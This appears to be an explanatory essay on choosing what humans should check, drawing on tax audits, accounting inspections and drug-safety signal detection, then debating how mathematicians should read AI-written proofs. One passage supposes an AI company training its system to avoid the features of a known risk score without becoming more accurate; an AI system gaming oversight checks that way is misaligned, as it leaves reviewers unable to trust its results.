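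The researchers used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then calculated the gap in two ways, which gave a likely underestimate of 0.81 percentage points and a likely overestimate of 1.34, compared with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. They checked the assumptions behind these estimates on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina whose race they could find in voter records.

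Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts, so higher underreporting by Black claimants could not explain it.

The researchers then used almost 72,000 random audits to simulate other selection rules. They needed random audits because ordinary audit records can't show what the IRS would have found on returns it didn't audit. Selecting people by the amount of tax credits they were predicted to have overclaimed, as the main IRS program for these claimants did, picked Black claimants more often than other claimants, while selecting by predicted total underreported tax picked them less often.

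Two invented taxpayers show how this can happen. The first hides most of their business income to appear poor enough for the credit, and underpays by $8,000, of which $2,000 is credit. The second claims a nephew who did not live with them for long enough, and receives $3,000 too much in credit. A score for overclaimed credit ranks the second taxpayer higher, while a score for total underpayment ranks the first higher. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the most underreporting were disproportionately non-Black people with hidden business income, and that Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules for claiming children.

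The choice of target also affects cost. The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of these claimants by mail, which is much cheaper than a meeting. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting total underreporting would make each audit more expensive but detect more unpaid tax.

Someone who ranks AI results for human study faces the same choice when deciding what counts as harm in the priority formula. A laboratory might build its score around broken citations because they are quick to confirm. Readers would then be sent to papers with long reference lists, even if the most harmful mistakes were in data analyses that cite almost nothing. The laboratory could find out what its score misses by having people check a random sample for every kind of error.

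### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Accountants who audit a company look for *material* misstatements, those large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, rather than every mistake in its books. They often start with a threshold of 5% of profit before tax, so for a company with a pre-tax profit of $6 million, errors would be material if they added up to $300,000.

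Suppose customers owe this company $10 million on several thousand invoices. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditors treat the total as a line of ten million separate dollars. They choose a random starting point in the first $100,000 and select every 100,000th dollar from there, for 100 dollars in all. They check each invoice that contains a selected dollar. An invoice for $50,000 has a 50% chance of selection, one for $500 has a 0.5% chance, and any invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

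If the auditors find no errors, the rule of three applies to dollars instead of invoices. They can say with 95% confidence that less than $300,000, or 3% of the $10 million, is overstated. They needed a sample of 100 because $300,000 was the limit they had set.

Suppose the auditors find that an invoice recorded as $5,000 should have been $4,000, an overstatement of 20%. The selected dollar represents $100,000, so their best estimate of the total overstatement is $20,000. The 95% upper limit rises from $300,000 to about $335,000. This is above the material amount, so they have to do more testing before they can accept the figure.

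Monetary-unit sampling works well for finding inflated amounts but poorly for finding missing ones. An invoice that the company never recorded contributes no dollars to the list, so the auditors can't select it. To find omissions, they have to start from other records, for instance by picking delivery records and checking that each one led to an invoice.

To adapt the method to AI-written proofs, people could count the later results that depend on each proof. A lemma used in 200 papers would be 200 times as likely to be selected as a lemma used in one. But a proof that nobody uses yet would never be selected, even though it might become important later. Adding one to every count would give such proofs a chance of being selected.

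### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each accounting firm's audits and reports how many had serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* say that it generally chooses audits by both risk-based and random methods, and that firms cannot influence the choice. Within each audit, inspectors concentrate on areas that are complex or risky, or where they have often found problems.

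The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a deficiency rate for all inspected firms of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately picked many of the audits for their high risk, so the 2024 figure does not mean that 39% of all company audits in the United States were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Both points are correct, although the center represents the audit industry, which has an interest in making the figures look less alarming.

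Changes in the deficiency rate over time can also mislead. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky and 900 are ordinary. If 30% of the risky audits and 3% of the ordinary ones are deficient, the true rate is 5.7%. Inspectors who choose 40 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones should find a rate of about 25%. If they choose 20 risky and 30 ordinary ones the next year, the rate should fall to about 14%, even though the firm has not improved.

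This matters for interpreting the recent drop in the four largest firms' combined deficiency rate. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the 2025 drop was due to random variation, and says that a change in the firms' audits, the inspection method or the regulator's attitude must explain it.

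Inspecting a fixed number of randomly chosen audits each year, and reporting the results separately, would help distinguish these explanations. Inspectors would have to use the same method and standards as before. The sample would need to be fairly large, since finding no deficiencies in a dozen random inspections would show only that a firm's deficiency rate is below about 22%.

The PCAOB's mostly new board plans to examine each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. An AI regulator could similarly examine how a company tests its system instead of reading the system's proofs. This might reveal the cause of many errors at once, but procedures that seem sound when described can still fail. The regulator would still need to read some randomly chosen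 proofs to find out whether the procedures work.

### Whether the chance of an audit changes behaviour

Audits can also prevent errors by making people more careful. A simple calculation suggests that they should prevent very few. Suppose someone hides an amount of tax *T*, has a probability *p* of being caught, and must then pay the tax plus a penalty of *k* times the tax. The expected gain is

$$T - p(1+k)T$$

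which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 75%, cheating pays on average unless the chance of being caught is at least 57%. The IRS audits about 0.5% of returns.

Most people still pay partly because employers and banks report much of their income to the tax agency, which can then spot a false figure without an audit. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups warning that it might audit them. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how people reported income that employers and banks had already reported, where there was almost no evasion to prevent.

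American evidence suggests that audits can raise more revenue later than they do initially. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that a dollar spent on audits initially brings in $2.17 on average. Using random audits, they found that the effect on people's later tax payments was worth at least three times the initial revenue. Counting both, an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

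No one has run a comparable experiment on the makers and users of AI systems, but similar reasoning may apply to them. Suppose independent readers check a random 5% of a company's AI-written results and catch 60% of the errors they read. Any one faulty result then has only a 3% chance of being caught, which gives the company little incentive to fix it. But if the company's system repeats a mistake in 200 results, and readers select each result independently, the chance that all 200 escape is 0.97<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.2%. Random spot-checks should therefore deter systematic errors much more strongly than isolated ones, as long as getting caught has serious consequences, such as having to recheck every similar result before anyone accepts more of the company's work.

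A scientist who publishes two AI-assisted papers a year has much less to fear from the same spot-checks. For such users, an equivalent of the employer's report may work better. A journal could require authors to submit their data and code, and use software to recalculate every number in every paper. This would probably expose wrong numbers, but not overbroad claims or badly chosen methods.

Risk-based checks are also a weaker deterrent when the people being checked know how cases are selected. The IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential because taxpayers could use them to avoid an audit. An AI company that knew which features raised a risk score could train its system to avoid those features without making its results any more accurate. It could not do this if readers chose results at random, so readers can publish a random selection rule in full.

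## Drug-safety monitoring and the flagging of reports for experts

To find side effects that clinical trials missed, drug regulators rely heavily on reports from patients, health workers and drug companies about harm that a medicine may have caused. The European Medicines Agency's database received 1,765,581 such reports in 2025, or about 4,800 a day, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many were follow-ups, but the reports still covered about 1.1 million cases, far more than experts can study. Regulators therefore use statistics to decide which combinations of drug and event the experts should look at.

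### Counting reports in a two-by-two table

The usual method, *disproportionality analysis*, checks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on other drugs. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

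The *proportional reporting ratio* is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{2\%}{0.1\%} = 20$$

This does not mean that the drug makes the event 20 times as likely, because the table contains only people for whom someone filed a report and leaves out everyone who took the drug without trouble. But regulators can use the method without knowing how many people took each drug. If people report only 5% of all side effects, and that share is the same for every drug and event, the ratio is unaffected.

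*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set a widely used threshold for a flag. A drug-event pair must have at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value above 4 a little less than 5% of the time. In the example, chi-squared is about 354.

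The method produced 481 flags when applied to UK reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, or about 82 flags, needed further evaluation. The known side effects show that the method detects real harm, but most of the flags gave experts no new information.

### Why small counts mislead

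Suppose a new drug has only ten reports, one of which mentions the event. The ratio is 10% / 0.1% = 100, five times as high as in the first example, but it depends on a single patient. The three-report minimum excludes this case, but not every weak one. If four of 1,000 reports mention the event, the ratio is 4 and chi-squared is about 9, which is enough for a flag. A large database contains so many drug-event combinations that chance will produce many counts like this.

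*Bayesian shrinkage* reduces the problem by pulling a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's global database of reports, uses a measure called the *information component*:

$$\text{IC} = \log_2 \frac{O + 0.5}{E + 0.5}$$

Here *O* is the observed number of reports and *E* is the number expected if the event were as common among the drug's reports as in the whole database. An IC of 0 means the event appears as often as expected, and each extra point doubles the ratio. Adding 0.5 to both numbers greatly reduces a ratio based on a single report but hardly changes one based on many. Analysts usually flag a combination only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC is above 0.

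| Reports of the event | Expected | Observed / expected | After shrinkage | Lower end of IC interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | −2.2 |
| 4 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 3.1 |

Only the last combination gets a flag. The second meets the threshold of Evans and colleagues but narrowly misses this one.

William DuMouchel's *Gamma Poisson Shrinker* uses the same idea, but it uses the whole database to estimate how much the ratios normally vary and shrinks each one accordingly. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* reports that two methods without shrinkage produced more flags than the two Bayesian ones. However, *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research project, found that the choice of statistic matters less than where analysts set the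 threshold. A lower threshold catches problems earlier but gives experts more flags to check.

### Adding the quality of the reports

Twenty detailed reports from eight countries are much better evidence than twenty nearly blank forms from one clinic, but both give the same ratio. In 2014 the Uppsala centre therefore adopted *vigiRank*, which scores each combination on five things: disproportionate reporting, the number of nearly complete reports, the number of recent reports, the number with a written account of the case, and the number of countries the reports came from.

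The program starts from −3.45, adds weighted points for each feature to get a total *x*, and converts this into a probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example with eight reports from several countries. Three are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account. Together with disproportionate reporting, these features raise the total to −1.45 and the score to 0.19, where the highest possible score is 0.34. Disproportionate reporting alone would give a score of 0.023.

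The centre first tested vigiRank on old data, using 264 combinations that European regulators had investigated and 20 times as many randomly chosen combinations that were not listed side effects. Given one combination of each kind, vigiRank ranked the investigated one higher 77.5% of the time, a modest improvement over simply counting reports, which did so 70.7% of the time. The figure for the information component was 73.6%.

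Caster and colleagues then measured how vigiRank performed in use. Staff assessed 194 combinations, starting with the highest scores, and experts eventually judged six of them to be *signals*, meaning possible side effects worth warning other countries about. Between 2009 and 2013, when the centre relied on disproportionality alone, 1,592 assessments produced 19 signals. The number of assessments per signal fell from 84 to 32.

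Part of that gain may come from how staff used the two methods. With vigiRank they worked down from the top of a ranked list, whereas earlier they had assessed every combination that newly crossed a threshold. The centre had also reorganised its staff, which may have contributed. The estimate of vigiRank's success rate is imprecise because it is based on only six signals (the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 6.6%). Because staff did not assess a random sample of the low-scoring combinations, the trial can't show how many real side effects vigiRank ranked too low.

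### From flag to warning

The European Medicines Agency publishes figures for each stage between a report and a warning. The stages in the table overlap but do not form a single funnel, because national regulators monitor many medicines themselves.

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries produced, covering 2,799 substances | 14,555 |
| Possible signals that agency staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
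| Possible signals from this group that reached the EU's drug-safety committee | 33 |
| Signals the committee assessed, including 27 from national regulators | 60 |
| Signals that led to new product information | 26 |

Staff first screen the statistical summaries, which they produce every month for some substances and every three or six months for others. They then examine the more promising combinations in detail at the *validation* stage, and most possible signals go no further. In 2025 the agency closed 894 of the 1,201 possible signals, kept monitoring 99 and had not finished with 175. If the evidence seems strong enough, the committee member or country responsible for the medicine must confirm the signal before the full committee assesses it.

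By the end of the year the committee had finished assessing 39 of its 60 signals. It recommended new product information for 26, including an appendicitis warning for the antipsychotic clozapine, and routine monitoring for 12. The other one, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a wider EU review.

Statistical screening of databases produced 68% of the 1,201 possible signals, and 27% came from scientific papers. A rule that selects machine-written results by counts should likewise let people add a result because they noticed a problem. The European Medicines Agency advises its reviewers to specify and test their decision process in advance as far as possible, and to document every decision.

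From 2018 to 2025 the agency also tried having companies monitor the same database for signals about selected medicines. The companies submitted 61 separate signal notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. This second search of the same reports added very little, although companies may have little desire to find fault with their own products.

### Testing the methods on known problems

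Researchers can test a flagging method by checking whether it would have caught side effects that are now known. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010) describes such a test by the European Medicines Agency. Statistical screening would have revealed the problem significantly earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of cases involving a clinically important side effect.

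*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* summarises a comparison of several methods on databases from companies, countries and international bodies. Methods that caught more side effects often had a larger share of false flags, and none was best everywhere. Flags also became less reliable as a drug aged, partly because more kinds of people took it and unrelated reports accumulated.

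These tests have two weaknesses. First, once a side effect is on the label, doctors recognise and report it more often, which makes it easier for a statistical method to find. Second, a flag counted as false may be a real side effect that nobody has confirmed yet. The Uppsala centre reduced the first weakness by testing vigiRank on data from the end of 2004, before regulators had acted on most of the side effects.

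### Language models as assessors

Interest in using language models for drug-safety monitoring is growing. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found 83 studies published since January 2022. Researchers have mostly treated the models as aids for finding, sorting and documenting reports.

In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge if a drug caused an adverse event. Three experts and several GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 models assessed 337 drugs in 55 American cases, using categories that ranged from "certain" to "unlikely". The models matched the experts' majority verdict 58.3% to 80.4% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. The experts rated 60.8% of the drugs "unlikely",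 so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the worst result.

The best configuration did well on clear cases but poorly on those the experts rated "possible", where its F1 score was only 29%. Human assessors would most want help with those cases. Its five runs also agreed with one another more than the experts did, so rerunning it would rarely expose a mistake. Ha and colleagues conclude that such models could help with preliminary sorting but should not decide alone. The models tested are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and they received neatly organised data instead of the original reports.

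Sorting individual reports seems easier. *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* describes a program that found 86% of the reports that needed individual assessment, and 89% of the reports it selected did need it. When staff receive more reports than they can read, they can raise the cut-off to keep the workload steady, but more of the important reports will go unread.

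### When the reports mislead

All these methods can fail if the reports are distorted. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) use almost 40 million reports from the WHO's database to illustrate the problems in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*. People report only a fraction of side effects, and the fraction varies with the severity of the event, the age of the drug and the attention it gets. If doctors became twice as likely to report the event in the first example, but only for that drug, the ratio would rise from 20 to about 39 without any change in the drug.

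Publicity can produce clusters of reports. Up to 1998, the database contained one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, then claimed a connection, and in 1999 there were 42 reports when 0.4 were expected. Lawsuits can also produce clusters. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, when 101 were expected. But 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, probably because of one court case. Without that cluster, there were 67 reports, fewer than the 97 expected.

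*Masking* hides real side effects. In the first example, if another drug became notorious for causing the event and 19,000 new reports linked the two, the event would make up almost 2% of reports on drugs other than the first. The first drug's ratio would fall from 20 to about 1, and its flag would disappear.

Fusaroli and colleagues show how reports about some drugs can hide a possible side effect of another. Cholesterol-lowering statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and accounted for many of the reports of it. In 2003 the database had 15 reports of the condition for the antidepressant venlafaxine when 23 would have been expected, so there seemed to be no problem. Removing the statin reports leaves 14, with only six expected. The ordinary analysis did not show the excess until 2010. Covid-19 vaccines created a similar risk because they accounted for more than 10%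 of the WHO's reports by July 2022, according to *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator* (2024).

A comparison can also mislead because the patients differ. Polio vaccine had 36 reports of slow growth, compared with 11 expected, but most people who get the vaccine are small children, the group in which doctors notice slow growth. Among children aged 28 days to 2 years, there were 34 reports, compared with 31 expected.

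Experts sometimes find a signal in a few detailed reports even when the number of reports is not unusual. The asthma drug montelukast has never had an unusual number of reports of sensitivity to sunlight, but experts identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient started again.

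### A table for AI errors

A laboratory could use the same table for errors in AI-written results, with a model version in place of the drug and a type of error in place of the event. Suppose people have reported these errors in proofs:

| | Theorem weaker than claimed | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Earlier versions | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

Weak theorems make up 6% of the reports on the new version and 1% of those on earlier ones, so the ratio is 6 and the combination easily qualifies for a flag. An expert would then read the 30 reports and look for a common cause. If the expert finds one, a machine could search all the new version's proofs for it.

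The laboratory would first need a steady supply of error reports, each giving the model version, the field and a description of the error. It would also need consistent names for the errors. Fusaroli and colleagues found only three reports of "respiratory tract infection" for one cancer treatment, about as many as expected, but 109 when they included related terms such as pneumonia. If some readers write "weak theorem" and others write "missing case" or "trivial statement" for the same error, its reports could be split across several rows and never reach the threshold.

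The comparison group causes more difficulty. If mathematicians have switched to the new version while chemists still use the old one, the new version will have a larger share of reports about proofs even if its proofs are better. Comparing the versions within mathematics would help, just as comparing children with children did for the polio vaccine. But the method would still miss errors that all versions share. If every version misreads the same definition equally often, the ratio will be about 1 and the error won't be flagged.

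An improvement can also look like a new fault. Suppose that for every 10,000 results, readers report 100 errors in the old version, ten of them weak theorems. In the new version they report ten weak theorems again but only 20 other errors. Weak theorems now make up a third of the reports instead of a tenth, so the ratio is 3.3 and the new version gets a flag, although it produces no more weak theorems than the old one.

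The analogy is weakest for results that nobody reads. A patient who gets a rash will notice it even if no expert is studying the drug. Some machine results fail just as visibly, as when a program crashes or a proposed drug does nothing in a laboratory test. But a false lemma in an unread proof has no visible effect, so nobody reports it.

Suppose 200 of a million proofs rest on the same misread definition, and people read 1% of the proofs. On average, they will read two of the 200. If they notice half of these errors and report half of those they notice, the laboratory can expect 0.5 reports. It has only about a 1.4% chance of getting the three reports it needs for a flag.

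Random spot-checks can fill this gap because readers examine results nobody has complained about and count the sound ones, which a database of complaints leaves out. If readers check 300 random proofs from each version and find 12 weak theorems in one and two in the other, they can directly compare error rates of 4% and 0.7%. The laboratory should keep these findings separate from voluntary reports, or the fields it spot-checks most will appear to have the most errors.

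## Reading to check and reading to understand

A laboratory can use random spot-checks to estimate how many of its proofs contain weak theorems. Many mathematicians instead read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and what else they can do with the idea. Readers have limited time for both, and the dispute over which should come first rests mostly on argument and testimony.

### Proof as a social process

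In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They described a proof as a message from one mathematician to others. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after people have read the proof, looked for holes in it, simplified it, taught it and used it in other work. Few theorems go through this process. The three cited an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignored.

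*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a forensic psychiatrist who works with Lean, gives cases for and against relying on this process. In 1993 a referee's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and repairing it took a year. But Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after it appeared. Nobody had noticed, because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's technical arguments line by line.

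William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding and that theorems are only a means to it. He thought colleagues disliked the computer proof of the four-colour theorem mainly because it explained so little, not because they doubted it. He also recalled that early in his career he proved so many results about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly, and in such a forbidding style, that other people left the field, although plenty of good questions remained. This is one man's account of his own career, but it suggests that producing many correct proofs quickly can drive people away from a field, even when a human writes them.

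Collas (2026) has since made this point more strongly in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue.

### The attack on mass-produced proofs

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors from 1979, returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They object that an AI system may formalise the wrong statement, that proof checkers are fallible software, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is perfect.

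Their evidence against the checkers is serious. They report that in 2026 Lean accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about number sequences, and that an independent checker also missed the error. One false lemma in a shared library would let anyone prove anything. But people can add more checkers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs in different languages accepted Levent Alpöge's proof. Fukui adds that two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid one.

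DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers will always report failure. The Riemann proof has already refuted that.

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about usefulness is harder to dismiss. They argue that a machine-checked proof carries a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". That bit can still be valuable. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a verified proof of the hypothesis would make them hold without that condition. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting such conditions, and that the theorems were worth having anyway. Even if the bit is very valuable, it doesn't help a mathematician with the next problem.

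As a test, they propose that an AI company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The company would then have to do the work of explaining the proof instead of leaving it to readers. But the company would choose its best result, so readers would learn nothing about the other 721 manuscripts from a successful talk.

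### A defence of the release

In *The Mathocalypse*, by contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) defends the release, arguing that anyone, including an unpopular company, may try to solve an open problem, and that no one could enforce a ban. But he too wants human understanding to stay at the centre of the field, partly because he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas behind the release's 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. András Juhász of Oxford agrees with Aaronson in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

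The two sides differ over whether an unread proof does harm. If people can ignore it, Aaronson is right that it does little harm. DeMillo and Lipton think people can't, because sorting good manuscripts from bad will take up their time. They also cite Terence Tao's warning that an undigested solution discourages people from looking for a more illuminating one. Thurston's experience with foliations makes his warning plausible, but it will take years to see whether people abandon the problems in the OpenAI release.

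### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he does not *know* the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between someone who wants to establish a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but people also learn by playing the sceptic themselves. In an example Friedman borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, you try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, and by failing you see why two is the limit. Someone who reads only a certificate gets the answer without that experience.

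Friedman's argument sets too high a standard for trust, since it implies that mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use. Fukui points out that no referee ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Lean is also an unusual authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its check, and dozens of people did so within a day of the Riemann proof's release. But the argument still holds for understanding. Repeating the check makes people surer that the theorem is true but doesn't help them understand why, so a result can deserve close reading even when nobody doubts it.

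### Mathematicians who have tried to digest a machine proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had long worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than known methods give is intractable. OpenAI's release included a proof with a Lean certificate.

Moshkovitz reported her first impressions that night. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked an AI model for two basic properties of one component, it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper. She had still learned a lot in one evening, though only a specialist could have. She had learned that the proof depends on a strange new recursive code, and that the work also settles the conjecture's main applications without using the conjecture.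 She suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

Alpöge's experience suggests what such reading can lead to. OpenAI had published an argument about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he immediately recognised it as a version of Sergei Stepanov's method with one ingredient missing. His own Riemann proof, released 45 days after the OpenAI manuscripts, also descends from Stepanov's method. He does not say that reading the argument gave him the idea. But he could recognise the method only because he already knew it well, and a certificate would not have shown it to him.

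The Riemann proof is an example of how much faster people can outline an argument than understand it. On the day of its release, volunteers began *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that divides the proof into 14 components. A day later, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page account, written with three AI systems, and the day after that it had grown to 265 pages. But Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why.

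In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow comes first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is second, because its strategy is clear but someone still needs to write it up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have worked through the AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and quotes a mathematician who calls the implications "staggering".

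These readers chose famous problems close to their own work, which is a sensible way to find ideas but leaves most of OpenAI's manuscripts to other people. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invite anyone, including students, to improve the write-ups and complete their citations. Such work currently earns little credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded the proof of an open problem.

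### Two rankings of the same four results

Someone who reads to check wants results that are likely to be wrong or costly if wrong. Someone who reads to understand wants ideas that people can reuse, and the result may be certainly correct. The priority formula for checking counts the days of wasted work that an hour of reading prevents. A similar formula for understanding counts the days of later work that an hour of reading saves:

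$$\text{understanding priority} = \frac{\text{days saved if people can reuse the idea} \times \text{chance that the reader grasps it}}{\text{reading hours}}$$

The table applies both formulas to four invented results. The hospital analysis and the minor lemma have the same checking figures as in the earlier example.

| Result | Reading hours | Chance wrong × days lost × chance caught | Checking priority | Days saved × chance grasped | Understanding priority |
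|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis for a hospital trial | 20 | 5% × 1,000 × 50% = 25 | 1.25 | 2 × 50% = 1 | 0.05 |
| Unchecked proof with a new technique | 40 | 20% × 400 × 50% = 40 | 1.0 | 120 × 50% = 60 | 1.5 |
| Proof of a minor lemma | 4 | 30% × 10 × 80% = 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 × 80% = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lean-checked proof of a famous conjecture | 200 | 0.1% × 5,000 × 50% = 2.5 | 0.0125 | 2,000 × 40% = 800 | 4.0 |

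The hospital analysis and the famous conjecture swap places in the two rankings. A laboratory with 200 expert hours could study the conjecture, which would save an expected 800 days of later work but prevent almost no damage. It could instead read the other three results in 64 hours and prevent about 67 days of damage. The unchecked proof with a new technique is second in both rankings, so it is a good choice for a laboratory that cannot decide between the two aims.

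The figures for understanding are much less certain than those for checking. A laboratory can estimate an error rate from a random sample, but nobody can predict how much work a new idea will save, so readers rely on taste and fame. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, welcomes the role of taste and urges mathematicians to decide for themselves which mathematics matters instead of waiting to see what AI does to the field.

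### Errors that people find by trying to understand

The two aims overlap when the error is in the statement. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula, which says that a solid with flat faces has

$$V - E + F = 2$$

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians took about another century to say exactly which solids the formula covers. They found the exceptions by trying the theorem on unusual shapes, as someone who wanted to use it would do. A reader who only confirmed that each line followed from the last could have missed them.

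Something similar happened with the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at the number 1, but Lean assigns it an arbitrary value there. Fukui recounts how Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the hypothesis as stated would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the number 1. Only people who knew what the statement was supposed to mean would have thought to check the value at 1.

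A proof still needs a mechanical check even when someone understands it well. Fukui believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. He had worked with the proof for a long time without seeing its gap. When he rebuilt the argument in Lean, he had to write down a step that his sixty-page paper had skipped. The paper had assumed that if a formula is not itself the square of another formula, its value can never be a square. This assumption fails for *t*² + 1, which is not the square of any polynomial but equals 1, a square, when *t* is 0.

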